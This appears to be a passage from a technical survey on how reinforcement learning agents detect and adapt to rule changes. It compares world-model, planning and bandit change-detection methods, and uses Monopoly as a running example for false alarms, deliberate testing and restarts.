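The researchers compared WorldCloner with plain PPO and with DreamerV2, which learns a neural world model and trains its policy entirely on simulated play. The table shows how many steps in the real game each agent took to reach 95% of its final performance, averaged over three runs.

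| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
| Lava becomes safe, which opens a shortcut | 139,000 | Never adapted | 83,000 |
| Lava becomes deadly, which closes a shortcut | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

WorldCloner needed 40% to 56% fewer steps than PPO. The results against DreamerV2 are mixed. The paper describes DreamerV2 as slightly better on the key change, but WorldCloner took 85% more steps. WorldCloner has a clearer advantage in computation, with 1.63 million policy updates on that task compared with DreamerV2's 382 million. DreamerV2 never found the lava shortcut because its old route still worked, so it never stepped on the lava and its model kept predicting a bad outcome.

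WorldCloner needed very few observations to correct its world model, but up to a million steps to retrain its policy network. In a four-player Monopoly game with 200 rolls, each player gets about 50 turns. If each turn counted as one step, a million steps would take 20,000 games, but a SAIL-ON trial often has 100 games.

### Detecting a change without a threshold

WorldCloner and the Monopoly agent both need the game described as named objects and features. *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector for agents that see only images. It uses DreamerV2's world model, which compresses each image into a short code and keeps a summary of what has happened so far. The model can estimate the probabilities of the possible codes from that summary, the current image, both or neither.

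The detector takes the estimate from both as its reference, and measures how far each of the other three is from it. Its measure of distance, D, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the same quantity that gave the average evidence from a roll of a loaded die. The agent raises no alarm as long as

D(history only) ≤ D(neither) − D(image only)

The left side is the surprise, meaning how much the new image changes what the model predicted from the history. The right side is how much closer the model gets to the reference with the image alone than with no information. Suppose the distance to the reference is 10 with neither image nor history and 3 with only the image, so the right side is 7. In a familiar game, the surprise might be 1. If the cars in Freeway vanish, it might jump to 9, which is more than 7, so the agent raises the alarm.

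A strange image can also lower the right side, because the model can't interpret it properly. If the image alone does worse than no information, the right side becomes negative. The agent then always raises an alarm, since a KL divergence is never negative.

Most detectors compare surprise with a fixed threshold, which the designer must choose by guessing how large future changes will be. Here the model calculates a new limit at every step, so there is no threshold to tune. The method requires a well-trained model, because early in training nearly everything triggers an alarm. Its mathematical justification assumes perfect training, so the designer can't set a guaranteed time between false alarms, as they can with CUSUM.

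Zollicoffer and colleagues compared their detector with RIQN, which uses several networks to predict the next observation and feeds the prediction errors into CUSUM. They tuned RIQN's settings for each game. The tests covered MiniGrid (the family of grid games that WorldCloner played), Atari games, and DeepMind Control's simulated robots.

| Games | False-alarm rate, KL bound | False-alarm rate, RIQN | Average detection delay |
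|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | At most 1% | 52% | KL bound at most about 0.1 steps on four of the changes; RIQN from almost 0 to 6.3 |
| Atari | At most 1% | 31% on average | KL bound shorter for all 12 changes |
| DeepMind Control | At most 1% | 27.5% on average | Each shorter for 12 of the 24 changes |

The delays sometimes differed greatly. When the researchers switched the boxers' bodies in Atari's Boxing, the KL bound detected the change almost at once, while RIQN took 509 steps on average. RIQN was faster on a pole-balancing task with increased damping, where it took 1.7 steps and the KL bound took 25. But RIQN's false-alarm rate on that task was as high as 68%, and a detector that constantly raises alarms will raise one soon after any change. Even a 1% rate could be too high for a long trial. If it applies to each step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false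 alarm in 100 steps is 63%.

The detector can also mistake an unfamiliar situation for a changed rule. In one grid, an agent that had always walked through a door from left to right raised an alarm when it first saw the door from the other side. Training the agent from both sides raised the detector's accuracy there from 49% to 91%. A Monopoly agent might similarly report a changed rule the first time the bank runs out of houses.

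An agent can't detect a loaded die from surprise alone. A model that has learned a fair die gives every face a probability of 1/6, so the surprise is ln 6 whichever face comes up. If sixes become twice as common, the surprise on each roll stays the same, and so does the average over many rolls. The agent has to keep track of which faces come up, as the tests for dice do.

### How the three methods compare

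| | Peng and colleagues | WorldCloner | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Named objects and relations, and enough play to record the rules | Named features and, in its tests, actions with fixed results | A well-trained neural world model |
| Time to detection | One step for the novelties it detected | Two or three failed predictions | From under one step to 113 steps on average |
| Does it identify the change? | Yes, as an altered fact or rule | Partly, as a new effect in the states it has seen | No |
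| Adaptation | Offline retraining | Real and simulated play, for up to about a million real steps | None |

The detection times come from different games, so they don't show which method is fastest. The methods that identify a change also depend more on their designers. An agent can report that Boardwalk's colour has changed only if its designers have listed "Boardwalk" and "colour" as separate items. The KL bound needs no such list, but its alarm doesn't show whether the change is in the rents, the dice or the board.

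### Retraining a neural world model after an alarm

Two 2026 robot control systems combine automatic detection with retraining, and both use DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2. The system in Domberg and Schildbach's *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) compares its model's predictions for the next 15 steps with what happens. If the error in either the observations or the rewards moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the robot starts retraining while it continues to operate.

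A simulated four-legged robot with a weakened hind leg walked steadily again after about 5,000 steps of retraining, or four minutes. A model car that had learned to drive in simulation became stable on a real track after about 10,000 steps and took about 40,000 to match its performance in simulation. Retraining doesn't always work. In one run with the four-legged robot, the measurements never settled and the system eventually ended the attempt.

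The researchers then put socks on the car's rear wheels to make them slip. The reward fell by about 20%, but the average prediction error hardly changed, because only the error in the car's turning speed had jumped and the system averaged over all the measurements. A Monopoly agent that averaged its errors over the whole board could miss a single changed rent in the same way. Checking each attribute separately would avoid this, but more checks would mean more chances of a false alarm.

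An agent that retrains must also decide what to do with its old data. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, used a simulated walking robot to compare three responses to a sudden change. In the first, the agent kept training on all its data. In the second, it kept the data but restarted the part of the world model that predicts what happens next. In the third, it kept the model but cut the replay buffer from about 150,000 steps to the latest 10,000, so that new data soon replaced the old. The table gives the average reward per episode over three runs.

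| Change and period | Keep everything | Restart the model | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubles, first 30,000 frames | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubles, next 60,000 frames | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motors lose half their strength, first 30,000 frames | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motors lose half their strength, next 60,000 frames | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Discarding old data gave the fastest recovery, while the agent that kept everything never recovered. In these comparisons, the response began at the known moment of the change. When Yang used a CUSUM detector to start the response instead, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no false alarms before the change in three runs. The agent recovered just as well. All the runs started from the same trained agent, so they are weaker evidence than three independent runs would be.

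Old data therefore protected SAC from forgetting but stopped this robot from adapting. Which effect matters more depends on the size of the change. When gravity rose by only 50%, the agent that kept all its data returned to a reward of about 900, while the one that discarded old data levelled off at about 716. A higher jail fine leaves nearly all of Monopoly unchanged, so an agent that discarded its old games would probably lose more than it gained.

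Designers can also build a network to make part of its knowledge easier to preserve. In later work, Balloch trained a world model to represent named concepts, such as whether a mug is in a microwave. During retraining, it retained these concepts much better than a similar model that wasn't trained to represent them. A Monopoly network could have a named output for each rent, which would make a changed rent easier to locate, but the policy would still have to adapt to it.

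### Adapting without retraining

An agent can avoid forgetting if its weights never change. *Scaling to Adapt* (Yan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained world models on many versions of two simple visual games, each with different hidden rules about what actions do. The model receives up to 256 examples, each showing the game before and after an action, and uses them to predict the results of other actions under the same rules. When the rules change, the agent gives the model new examples, much as a person might show a language model a few solved problems before posing another.

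The researchers tested the models on combinations of rules that had not appeared in training. The gain in accuracy from 256 examples increased with the amount of training, growing by 34.5 percentage points in one game and 75.7 in the other between the least and most trained models. In the first game, however, the most trained models became worse at navigating under new combinations of rules, even though the examples still improved their predictions.

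At 50 turns per game, a Monopoly agent could collect 256 examples in about five games, well within a trial. But Yan and colleagues gathered theirs by taking random actions, which would cost a Monopoly agent money. The model's training had also included each of the individual rules. A designer could train a Monopoly model on many different rents, fines and numbers of dice, but these tests don't show that it could then infer a kind of rule that was absent from its training, such as loans between players.

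## When should an agent test a rule on purpose?

An agent gets no evidence about a rule that affects only moves nobody makes. Thai and colleagues' 2023 Monopoly agent missed 20% of the hard relation novelties, although it detected every novelty of the other kinds. Thai and colleagues explain that some of these changes appear only when a player takes a particular action in a particular situation. In their example, a player must improve every property in a colour group in the same move or lose the improvement. The rule applied only to the green streets, which cost $920 for the set plus $200 per house. An agent that never completes the green group can play a whole trial without encountering the rule.

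Missing that rule does little harm, because it matters only to a player who owns all the green streets. But an agent could miss a favourable change in the same way. If the owner of the green group no longer had to pay rent anywhere else, an agent that avoided green because of its price would never find out.

### The lava shortcut

Researchers have tested a hidden favourable change in a simpler game. *NovGrid* (2022), which introduced a set of small grid worlds for such tests, divides changes into barriers, shortcuts and deltas. A barrier closes off an easy solution, a shortcut opens one, and a delta requires a different solution of similar difficulty. In the shortcut called LavaProof, the agent has to cross a maze with a pool of lava on the side nearest the goal. At first the lava destroys any agent that touches it, but later it becomes harmless while looking the same.

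DreamerV2 never found the shortcut across the lava, although Balloch and colleagues gave it 2.5 million steps in the changed maze. Its old route kept it off the lava. The other two agents, PPO and WorldCloner, found the shortcut because small variations in their moves eventually took them onto the lava, but they needed more than 25,000 steps to react. The shortcut raised their scores only from 0.972 to 0.991, so an agent that missed it would still seem to be playing almost perfectly.

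### What a test is worth

A deliberate test has a cost now and may pay off in later games, so its value depends on how many games are left. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an undiscovered change that would add 10 percentage points to the agent's win rate. To test for it, the agent has to play one game in an unusual way, which lowers its chance of winning that game by 20 points, or 0.2 expected wins. If 60 games remain after the test, the expected gain is

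0.05 × 0.10 × 60 = 0.3 wins

and the agent should run the test. If only 30 games remain, the expected gain is 0.15 wins, and it should not. The two sides balance at 40 games.

According to *An Optimal Policy for Learning Controllable Dynamics by Exploration* (2025), the best exploration policy changes over time for any agent that has a limited time to explore an unknown environment. Reinforcement learning usually looks for one fixed policy, which is simpler and suits tasks that go on more or less forever.

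An agent can also test too early, before the rule has changed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a 100-game trial contains this change, and that it is equally likely to begin at any point. A test in game 20 has a 2% chance of finding it, and the expected gain over the remaining 80 games is 0.16 wins. In game 50, the chance is 5% and the gain is 0.25 wins. In game 80, the chance is 8%, but only 20 games remain, so the gain falls to 0.16 wins. If the test loses the agent 0.2 wins, it is worthwhile only between about game 28 and game 72. If the agent knows that evaluators always introduce the change in the first 20 games, it should test soon after game 20.

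These figures assume that the test always works. If the agent tries to complete the green group and succeeds only half the time, the gain with 60 games left falls from 0.3 wins to 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 wins the test loses. The agent also has many rules it could test, and twenty separate tests at 0.2 wins each would lose four wins, so it should start with those that offer the most expected gain relative to the wins they lose.

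The agent can risk less by testing when it is already likely to lose. If it has only a 3% chance of winning the current game, a test can reduce its expected wins by at most 0.03, and the expected gain makes up for that even with just seven games left. However, a player who is losing badly can rarely afford the green streets. Other tests risk little at any time. For example, a player who already owns the green group can build one house before paying for three, and see whether the bank removes it.

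### Exploring after a plan fails

An agent has a much stronger reason to explore when an action that has always worked suddenly fails and it cannot reach its goal without it. Goel, Shukla and colleagues (2022), in *RAPid-Learn*, designed an agent for this situation. It plays a crafting game inspired by Minecraft, in which it has to collect wood and rubber on a 12-by-12 grid and make a pogo stick. A planner works out the steps from a written list of actions, each with its preconditions and effects. The agent then does the following:

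1. It follows the plan until an action doesn't have its expected effect.
2. It works out which states would let it carry on. These are states where the missing effect, or the effect of a later step, has come about, and from which the planner can still reach the goal.
3. It uses reinforcement learning to find a way to reach one of these states. It earns 1,000 points for doing so and loses 1 point for every other step. It loses 350 points if it achieves the effect but has made the goal unreachable, for example by using up a material.
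4. It saves what it has learned as a new routine, uses the routine whenever the same action fails, and then returns to the plan.

The agent has to relearn only the part of the task that broke. When it explores, it can try new actions and the failed action more often than others, and sometimes walk up to an unfamiliar object before it starts experimenting.

The researchers compared it with two agents that had learned the original game by reinforcement learning and kept training after the change. The table shows the average number of steps to adapt, with the faster of those two agents as the comparison.

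| Change | RAPid-Learn, guided | RAPid-Learn, random exploration | Continued training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trees break only with an axe, which the agent must fetch | 1,300 | 1,490 | 98,000 |
| The crafting table is on fire, and the agent must fetch water | 4,400 | 5,120 | 167,000 |
| The agent can no longer break trees for logs and must scrape planks off them | 2,010 | 1,720 | 68,600 |
| Rubber comes only from a new kind of tree, with a tap placed in front of it | 32,800 | 37,300 | Never adapted |
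| Axe and fire together, with the axe and water already in hand | 4,560 | 6,930 | 176,000 |

Continued training took 34 to 75 times as many steps as guided RAPid-Learn on the four changes where continued training worked. Most of the advantage probably comes from the planner, because guidance saved only 12% to 34% of the steps on four changes and required more on the fifth. A second form of guidance, which favoured the promising actions the agent had tried least, was slower than random exploration on three of the five changes.

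Later results were less impressive. In *NovelGym*, Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested the method on a similar task with a different learning algorithm. The method took about 66,000 to 252,000 steps to adapt to each of four harmful changes, while continued training took about 114,000 to 702,000. According to the paper's text, the planning agents adapted faster every time, but in its figures for the burning crafting table, the planning agent took 252,000 steps and continued training took 127,200.

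### Trying cheaper experiments first

An agent shouldn't start with thousands of steps of trial and error if a few experiments would solve the problem. Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues therefore made RAPid-Learn the last resort in a larger system, described in *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (2024). When an action has no effect, the agent can correct its description of the action and make a new plan, or simply repeat the action in case the failure was a fluke. It can then look for a missing precondition, such as holding a tool, and try other actions on the same object or the same action on similar objects. If all of this fails, it starts reinforcement learning.

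The researchers first tested the learning stage on four changes designed to make the less demanding experiments fail. Each trial gave the agent 50 attempts of up to 600 steps, during which it had to learn. Depending on the change, the agent made the pogo stick in 0% to 5% of attempts without the learning stage and 10% to 59% with it.

The benefit was much smaller in a broad test with 288 changes, 72 of which the developers had not seen. Adding the learning stage raised the post-change success rate from 64.4% to 66.6%. Each version of the agent went through the test only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

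In one of the 288 changes, the agent ran a useful experiment by accident. It normally collected rubber from a tap on a tree, but after the change it had to break the tap instead. It never tried this on purpose because its designers, to save time, had limited some experiments to actions that involve a single object. But sometimes a rival chopped down the tree that held the tap. The agent then planned to move the tap to another tree, and when it broke the tap to do so, it unexpectedly received rubber and could use that discovery from then on.

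### Favourable changes that cause no failure

An agent that explores only when something goes wrong will miss a change that makes the game easier. In one *NovelGym* test, a chest appeared that held every ingredient for the pogo stick. The planning agent never opened it because its old plan still worked. Goel and colleagues left that agent's results for this change blank because they did not count the chest as a novelty for it, so the scores don't show what it missed. The agents that continued training finished about three steps sooner on average, a small saving for a chest that replaces most of the task.

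More exploration can help, but the method matters. Balloch compared eleven exploration methods on a task with a lava shortcut, and some never found it. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the weights of the agent's network, did well when a different key began to open a door. NoisyNets and DIAYN, which trains an agent to behave in many distinct ways, were the two best methods on a simulated walking robot whose thighs became longer.

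The *NovelGym* tests also included agents with a "curiosity" reward for reaching situations they predict badly. Agents that continued training with this reward adapted to a change in trading in about 227,000 steps, compared with 351,000 without it, but they took 373,000 steps instead of 127,000 when the crafting table was on fire. *Curiosity-Driven Imagination* (2025) further develops the combination of curiosity and planning.

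Another approach is to explore more after detecting a change, as the system in *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) does. Many agents explore less as they learn, so they have almost stopped exploring by the time a rule changes. When the researchers added a "jump" action to a grid world, the system found a better route that used the jump, while a standard agent kept to its old route.

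This works only if the agent has something to detect. *DARLING* (2026) also combines detection with reinforcement learning. One of its test environments is a chain of five rooms with a nearby reward and a distant one, whose values swap at random times. After a swap, an agent that has been collecting the better reward gets less than before, which gives it a reason to explore. But if lava becomes safe, an agent that avoids it sees no change in its reward. It has to decide whether to test the lava without any sign of a change, as in the calculation with the 5% chance.

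A visible change that looks harmless is an intermediate case. The 2024 architecture gives the agent a limited time to investigate new things before it starts its main plan. For instance, if a stranger appears, the agent can try the actions it would use on characters it knows. Its old plan still works, but it might learn that the stranger gives away pogo sticks.

### Opponents and irreversible mistakes

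Testing a rule is riskier when the agent has opponents. A Monopoly player may have to trade for the last green street, and the seller may demand a property that completes a group of their own. The trade then strengthens a rival as well as weakening the agent, and the rival keeps the advantage even if the green rule turns out not to have changed. Opponents who learn could also use what the test reveals, though GNOME's fixed opponents can't.

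The results are also harder to interpret. If an opponent turns down a loan, the rules may forbid loans or the opponent may dislike the terms. Some behaviour appears only in response to the agent. In one version of the crafting game, a rival became willing to trade but otherwise acted as before. The component that watched other players for unusual behaviour never detected this change, because the agent could discover it only by approaching the rival.

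Tests can even create false evidence. When Goel and colleagues combined that component with the learning stage, the success rate fell to 61.9%, below the 64.4% of the agent that had neither. They suggest that the agent's experiments altered the game and led other players to act differently, and that the agent mistook this for a new change and explored even more.

A mistake that the agent can't undo is a more serious problem. RAPid-Learn's agent learns to avoid dead ends by reaching some and receiving a 350-point penalty, which works only because each attempt starts afresh. In one test of the 2024 system, birch trees that gave no rubber appeared alongside the familiar oaks, and the agent learned to destroy every birch so that its planner had to choose oaks. This was harmless because the game would soon reset, but the researchers acknowledge that without resets, the agent could destroy every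 remaining way to reach its goal.

Having more games left doesn't justify a test that could end all of an agent's future play. If the agent wins 70% of its games, the expected loss per remaining game is 0.7 wins times the chance of disaster. The expected gain in the earlier example is 0.005 wins per remaining game, so the test is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below about 0.7%. A robot that gave real lava a 5% chance of being safe would face a 95% chance of disaster, far above that limit. But in a Monopoly trial, a bankrupt agent starts the next game with $1,500 again, so a failed test can lose it at most one game.

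## When is it a mistake to adapt?

It can be a mistake for an agent to change how it plays after an alarm. If the alarm is false, adapting replaces a correct model of the game with a wrong one. Adapting also brings risk without benefit when the change is real but makes no difference to good play.

### What a false alarm does

If the agent mistakes an opponent's $50 loss in a hidden trade for a rise in one property's rent from $100 to $150, it will overvalue that property whenever it buys, sells or trades.

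The wrong figure also distorts how the agent interprets later evidence. When the next visitor pays $100, the agent expects their cash to fall by $150, so it may infer a second wrong rule, under which the visitor received a $50 bonus.

An agent usually discovers a mistaken belief about prices quickly because every payment contradicts it, but a mistaken belief about dice odds can last much longer. Suppose the agent decides that a fair die now shows a six a third of the time. Each roll adds an average of only 0.070 to the evidence against this, so with a threshold of 6.9 the agent needs about 99 rolls to correct its mistake, or about 25 rounds in a four-player game.

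If an agent resumes training its policy network after an alarm, as WorldCloner does, a false alarm will also make it retrain a policy that needed no change. If it has changed its world model too, it will practise in simulated games with the wrong rules.

### How small error rates add up

A false-alarm rate that looks harmless in one game can ruin a long trial. If the agent has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each game and the rules change after 50 games, the chance that it reaches the change without a false alarm is

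0.99⁵⁰ = 60.5%

This agent's SAIL-ON detection accuracy therefore can't average more than 60.5%, even if it detects every real change. To raise the limit to 95%, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% per game.

Monitoring several things at once makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the agent runs 20 independent statistical tests, on dice faces, card draws and so on, each with a 1% false-alarm rate per game. The chance of at least one false alarm in a game is then 18%, and only about one trial in 23,000 would get through 50 games without a false alarm.

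The usual correction is to divide the acceptable error rate among the tests. *A Near-Optimal Change-Detection Based Algorithm for Piecewise-Stationary Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2019) uses the rule behind this correction, which is that the chance of a false alarm with K detectors is at most K times the chance with one. If each of the 20 tests has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the total is again at most 1%. For the loaded die, making false alarms 20 times rarer adds about 36 rolls to the detection delay. The agent doesn't need to count rents or colours that it reads directly from the game state among the tests, because chance can't alter them.

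### Is one alarm enough?

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if real changes are rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the rules have changed, and the detector raises an alarm in 90% of changed games and 5% of unchanged ones. In 10,000 such situations, the rules have changed in 100, which produce 90 alarms. The other 9,900 produce 495 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is real is therefore

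90 / (90 + 495) = 15%

If the agent runs the test again on new evidence, 81 of the 90 real changes and about 25 of the 495 false ones produce a second alarm. A second alarm therefore raises the chance that the change is real to 77%.

The second alarm must be independent of the first. If the agent tests the same 60 rolls twice, an unusual number of sixes will probably set off both alarms, so the second adds almost no evidence that the rules have changed.

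Whether 15% is enough depends on what the agent stands to gain or lose. Suppose adapting to a real change adds 10 percentage points to its win rate, while adapting to a false one takes away 5. If p is the probability that the change is real, adapting helps on average when

10p > 5(1 − p)

which means p must be above one-third. After one alarm, adapting would cost the agent an average of 2.7 points. After two, it would gain 6.5.

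With the other figures unchanged, adapting after a single alarm could be justified if the detector's false-alarm rate were below about 1.8%. Weaker evidence would also be enough if the potential gain were larger. If adapting correctly added 30 points instead of 10, the agent could adapt when the chance that the change was real was only 14%.

### Safeguards and their cost in delay

Waiting for a second alarm is the simplest safeguard. If the agent tests once per game with the detector above and adapts only after alarms in two consecutive games, the average time to a false adaptation rises from 20 games to 420, and the average time to adapt to a real change rises from 1.1 games to 2.3. With 10 points at stake, the extra wait loses the agent about 0.12 wins, while a false adaptation that lasted 50 games would lose it 2.5.

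An agent takes much longer to confirm a change to a rule that rarely comes up. After seeing one surprising mortgage payment, it may not see another for several games. It can sometimes test the rule sooner by making a cheap transaction of its own.

*Gradual updating*, for example with an exponentially weighted moving average, limits how much any one observation can change an estimate. If each game's evidence gets a weight of one-fifth, the estimate takes about three games after a real change to move halfway to the new value and about ten to move 90% of the way. Gradual updating suits dice odds and other averages, but not exact amounts. If the jail fine has either stayed at $50 or risen to $200, an estimate of $80 is certain to be wrong.

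The agent can also *keep the old model* and continue to compare its predictions with the new model's. This takes more memory and computation but doesn't delay adaptation. In a SAIL-ON trial the old rules never return, so the old model is useful only for reversing an adaptation to a false alarm.

An agent needs less evidence to adapt if it can undo a mistake. Suppose 50 games remain and the agent would discover a false adaptation after ten. Adapting wrongly would lose it 0.5 wins, while adapting correctly would gain it 5, so adapting is worthwhile if there is more than a 9% chance that the change is real. One alarm raises that chance to 15%, which is enough if the agent must either adapt now or never adapt. But if the agent can test again after one more game, it should wait, because waiting reduces its expected wins by only about 0.015 and usually prevents a false adaptation.

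A fourth safeguard is to *limit reliance on the new estimate*. For example, the agent could use the new dice odds to compare moves, but refuse any move that would risk bankruptcy under the old odds. If it believes the game now uses three dice, it may think it can't land on a hotel two squares ahead. Under this safeguard, it would still keep enough cash for the rent until it had more evidence. If the change is real, however, the agent will build houses later than it should.

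Outside a game, the agent may also be able to stop. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest stopping the agent when continuing could be dangerous, such as when a robot is working near people, and letting an operator decide how to retrain it. A false alarm then interrupts the agent's work but leaves its trained policy unchanged.

### False restarts in bandit problems

Researchers have studied the harm from false alarms most precisely in *multi-armed bandit* problems. The agent repeatedly chooses between several options, called arms, each of which gives a random reward with an unknown average. Its *regret* is the expected reward it loses by not always choosing the best arm. When a detector signals that the averages have changed, the agent can *restart* by discarding what it has learned and exploring again.

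Liu, Lee and Shroff (2017), in *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, showed that a false alarm can cost as much relearning as a real change. For each arm, they proved that the expected number of times the agent chooses it when another arm is better is at most

(G + F) × (4 ln T / Δ² + π²/3) + π²/3 + G × D + αT / K

Here G is the number of real changes, F the expected number of false alarms, and D the average detection delay. T is the number of choices, K the number of arms, and α the share of choices the agent makes at random to look for changes. Δ is the smallest gap between this arm and the best one during periods when it isn't the best.

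The first bracket adds real changes and false alarms together because the agent has to relearn after either. With 10,000 choices and a gap of 0.2, each restart adds about 924 to the limit. This is a worst case, so a restart usually does less harm.

Huang, Gerogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs*, separate the regret into five parts: false alarms, late detections, relearning, ordinary detection delays and forced exploration. The false-alarm part is

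C × T × A × (N + 1) × δ

where C is the most the agent can lose on one choice, A is the number of arms, N is the number of changes, and δ is the chance of a false alarm on one arm between changes. The formula charges each false alarm with the loss of the entire run. A detector needs observations from before a change in order to recognise it, and a false restart throws those away. The agent may then miss the next real change, and the proof assumes that it never recovers.

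In simulations, the algorithm usually recovered. The test problems had 100,000 steps, five arms and rewards from 0 to 1. The researchers allowed a false-alarm probability of about 0.3%, much higher than their theory recommends. With ten changes, the formula would allow a regret of about 17,400 from false alarms alone, but the best version's total regret was only 972. When changes were rare, 7% to 9% of the alarms were false. When the detectors missed a change, they typically missed about two in a row before catching the next.

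The table shows the average regret of three methods in these simulations. UCB (upper confidence bound) chooses the arm with the highest plausible average reward.

| Method | About 10 changes | About 100 changes | About 3,160 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB without restarts | 7,563 | 12,635 | 17,044 |
| UCB with a likelihood-ratio detector | 2,030 | 6,166 | 13,317 |
| MASTER | 13,289 | 14,121 | 16,481 |

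MASTER is a well-known method that is meant to detect changes without information about how often they occur. With about ten changes, its regret was much higher than that of the agent that never restarted.

Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, had already found the likely reason. MASTER's detection tests have such high thresholds that they need at least 1.24 billion steps to raise an alarm, and at least 143 billion for a two-armed bandit. MASTER never reported a change in the 100,000-step experiments.

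MASTER also starts new copies of its learning algorithm at random times, whether or not it has detected a change. It can later return to an older copy without erasing what that copy learned, so Gerogiannis and colleagues compare it to random restarting with some memory. Its regret was close to that of a simple agent with a 5% chance of restarting at every step. That agent restarts about 5,000 times in 100,000 steps, so almost all of its restarts are unnecessary when there are only ten real changes.

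These results suggest that a few false alarms do much less harm than constant restarts or a detector that never responds. But the same false-alarm rates may not suit Monopoly, because a bandit agent can relearn five averages in a few hundred steps, while a Monopoly agent may have only a few dozen games left.

### How much should the agent discard?

The harm from a false restart depends on how much data the agent discards. Huang and colleagues' agent discards its data on every arm when any arm appears to have changed. They argue that checking first whether the best arm has changed would take about as long as relearning. In earlier experiments they cite, resetting only some arms had no clear advantage unless the designer knew what kind of change to expect, and was sometimes worse.

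The same group extended this approach in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The new system still discards everything, and it outperformed the competing methods in nine kinds of bandit problem. Its mathematical guarantee covers only changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart.

A full reset is riskier when the agent monitors a whole game. *DARLING* tracks the reward for every combination of state, action and time step, and the probability of every possible next state. In a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions and 5 time steps, it monitors 200 rewards and 2,000 probabilities, and an alarm on any one of them clears all the records and restarts the learner. *DARLING* still performed better than its competitors, and its detection thresholds become stricter as a record gets longer.

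Restarting less drastically can help. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues, 2025) modifies an agent that restarts on a fixed schedule and forgets everything each time. Using partial, selective or better-timed restarts instead reduced regret by up to 91%. Since the original agent restarted whether or not its policy still worked, this figure doesn't show how much a partial reset would improve an agent that already waits for an alarm before restarting.

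Monopoly agents have a good reason to reset selectively, because their designers know how the game's rules relate to each other. A suspicious run of sixes is not evidence that the rent on Boardwalk has changed. If an agent responds by resetting only its dice counts, a false alarm erases only what it had learned about the dice.

### Real changes that need no response

A full restart can also be a mistake after a real change. Suppose the three arms of a bandit problem have average rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the last one rises to 0.5. Detecting this change is correct, but the first arm is still the best. In *Diminishing Exploration*, Li, Hsieh and Huang (2024) note that restarting after such changes is too conservative, and extend their method to avoid it.

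They also compare the methods' theoretical guarantees. With T choices, the upper limit on regret for some methods grows in proportion to √(MT), where M is the number of stretches between changes of any kind. For others, including the extended method, it grows in proportion to √(ST), where S is only the number of times a different arm becomes the best. If M is 100 and S is 4, √(ST) is one-fifth of √(MT).

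Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, go further, because even a new best arm may not justify a restart. The old one may be nearly as good, or may soon become the best again. They call an arm unsafe if, over some period of n steps, the total reward lost by choosing it reaches

√(K × n)

where K is the number of arms. A restart is necessary only when every arm has become unsafe. Their algorithm therefore monitors the differences between arms instead of the reward from each one. If all the rewards fall by the same amount, it has no reason to restart.

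Applied to Monopoly, this test shows that an agent can learn little from wins and losses alone. If the agent has two plans and a rule change makes its current plan 10 percentage points worse than the other, the loss reaches the limit when 0.1n = √(2n). That takes 200 games, twice the length of a typical trial. The agent shouldn't ignore such a change, but it needs better evidence than its results, such as a single rent payment, which can reveal a new rent long before the win rate does.

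An agent can also reduce false alarms by monitoring only the option it currently uses. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) tested versions of this idea, which assumes that only changes to the option that appears best matter. But the agent may not notice when another option improves and overtakes the current one.

In Monopoly, the agent can check whether a rule change matters by comparing its best moves under the old and new rules. If the jail fine rises from $50 to $51, hardly any of its best moves will change. The agent should still report the change, because reporting it counts toward the SAIL-ON detection score. An agent that uses a valuation formula can also safely update the fine in the formula, since this affects nothing else.

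Retraining a network over a $1 fine would be a mistake because it could alter skills unrelated to jail. Yang's walking robot also did worse when it overreacted to a modest rise in gravity by discarding its old data.

### Which changes affect fixed strategies?

Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, measured how rule changes affect players that don't deliberately adapt. They used two games, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two-player Texas Hold'em poker.

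In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table shows the standard payoffs to the player whose choice is on the left.

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 6 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 10 | P = 1 |

The researchers had 30 strategies play one another for 100 rounds per pair, first with these payoffs and then with 20 altered sets. They scored each strategy by its *win ratio*, so the two players' scores in a pairing always add up to 1. A strategy's *per-agent robustness* under a given change is its average score against all the others:

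robustness of i under change j = average of Aⱼ(i, m) over every opponent m

Here Aⱼ(i, m) is the score of strategy i against strategy m after change j. The researchers consider a strategy robust if this score stays close to its original average and varies little from one change to another.

The *global impact* of a change is the average amount by which it moves the scores, in either direction:

impact of j = average of |Aⱼ(i, m) − A(i, m)| over all pairs

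where A(i, m) is the score before the change. If one player's score falls from 0.60 to 0.45 and the opponent's rises from 0.40 to 0.55, both contribute 0.15.

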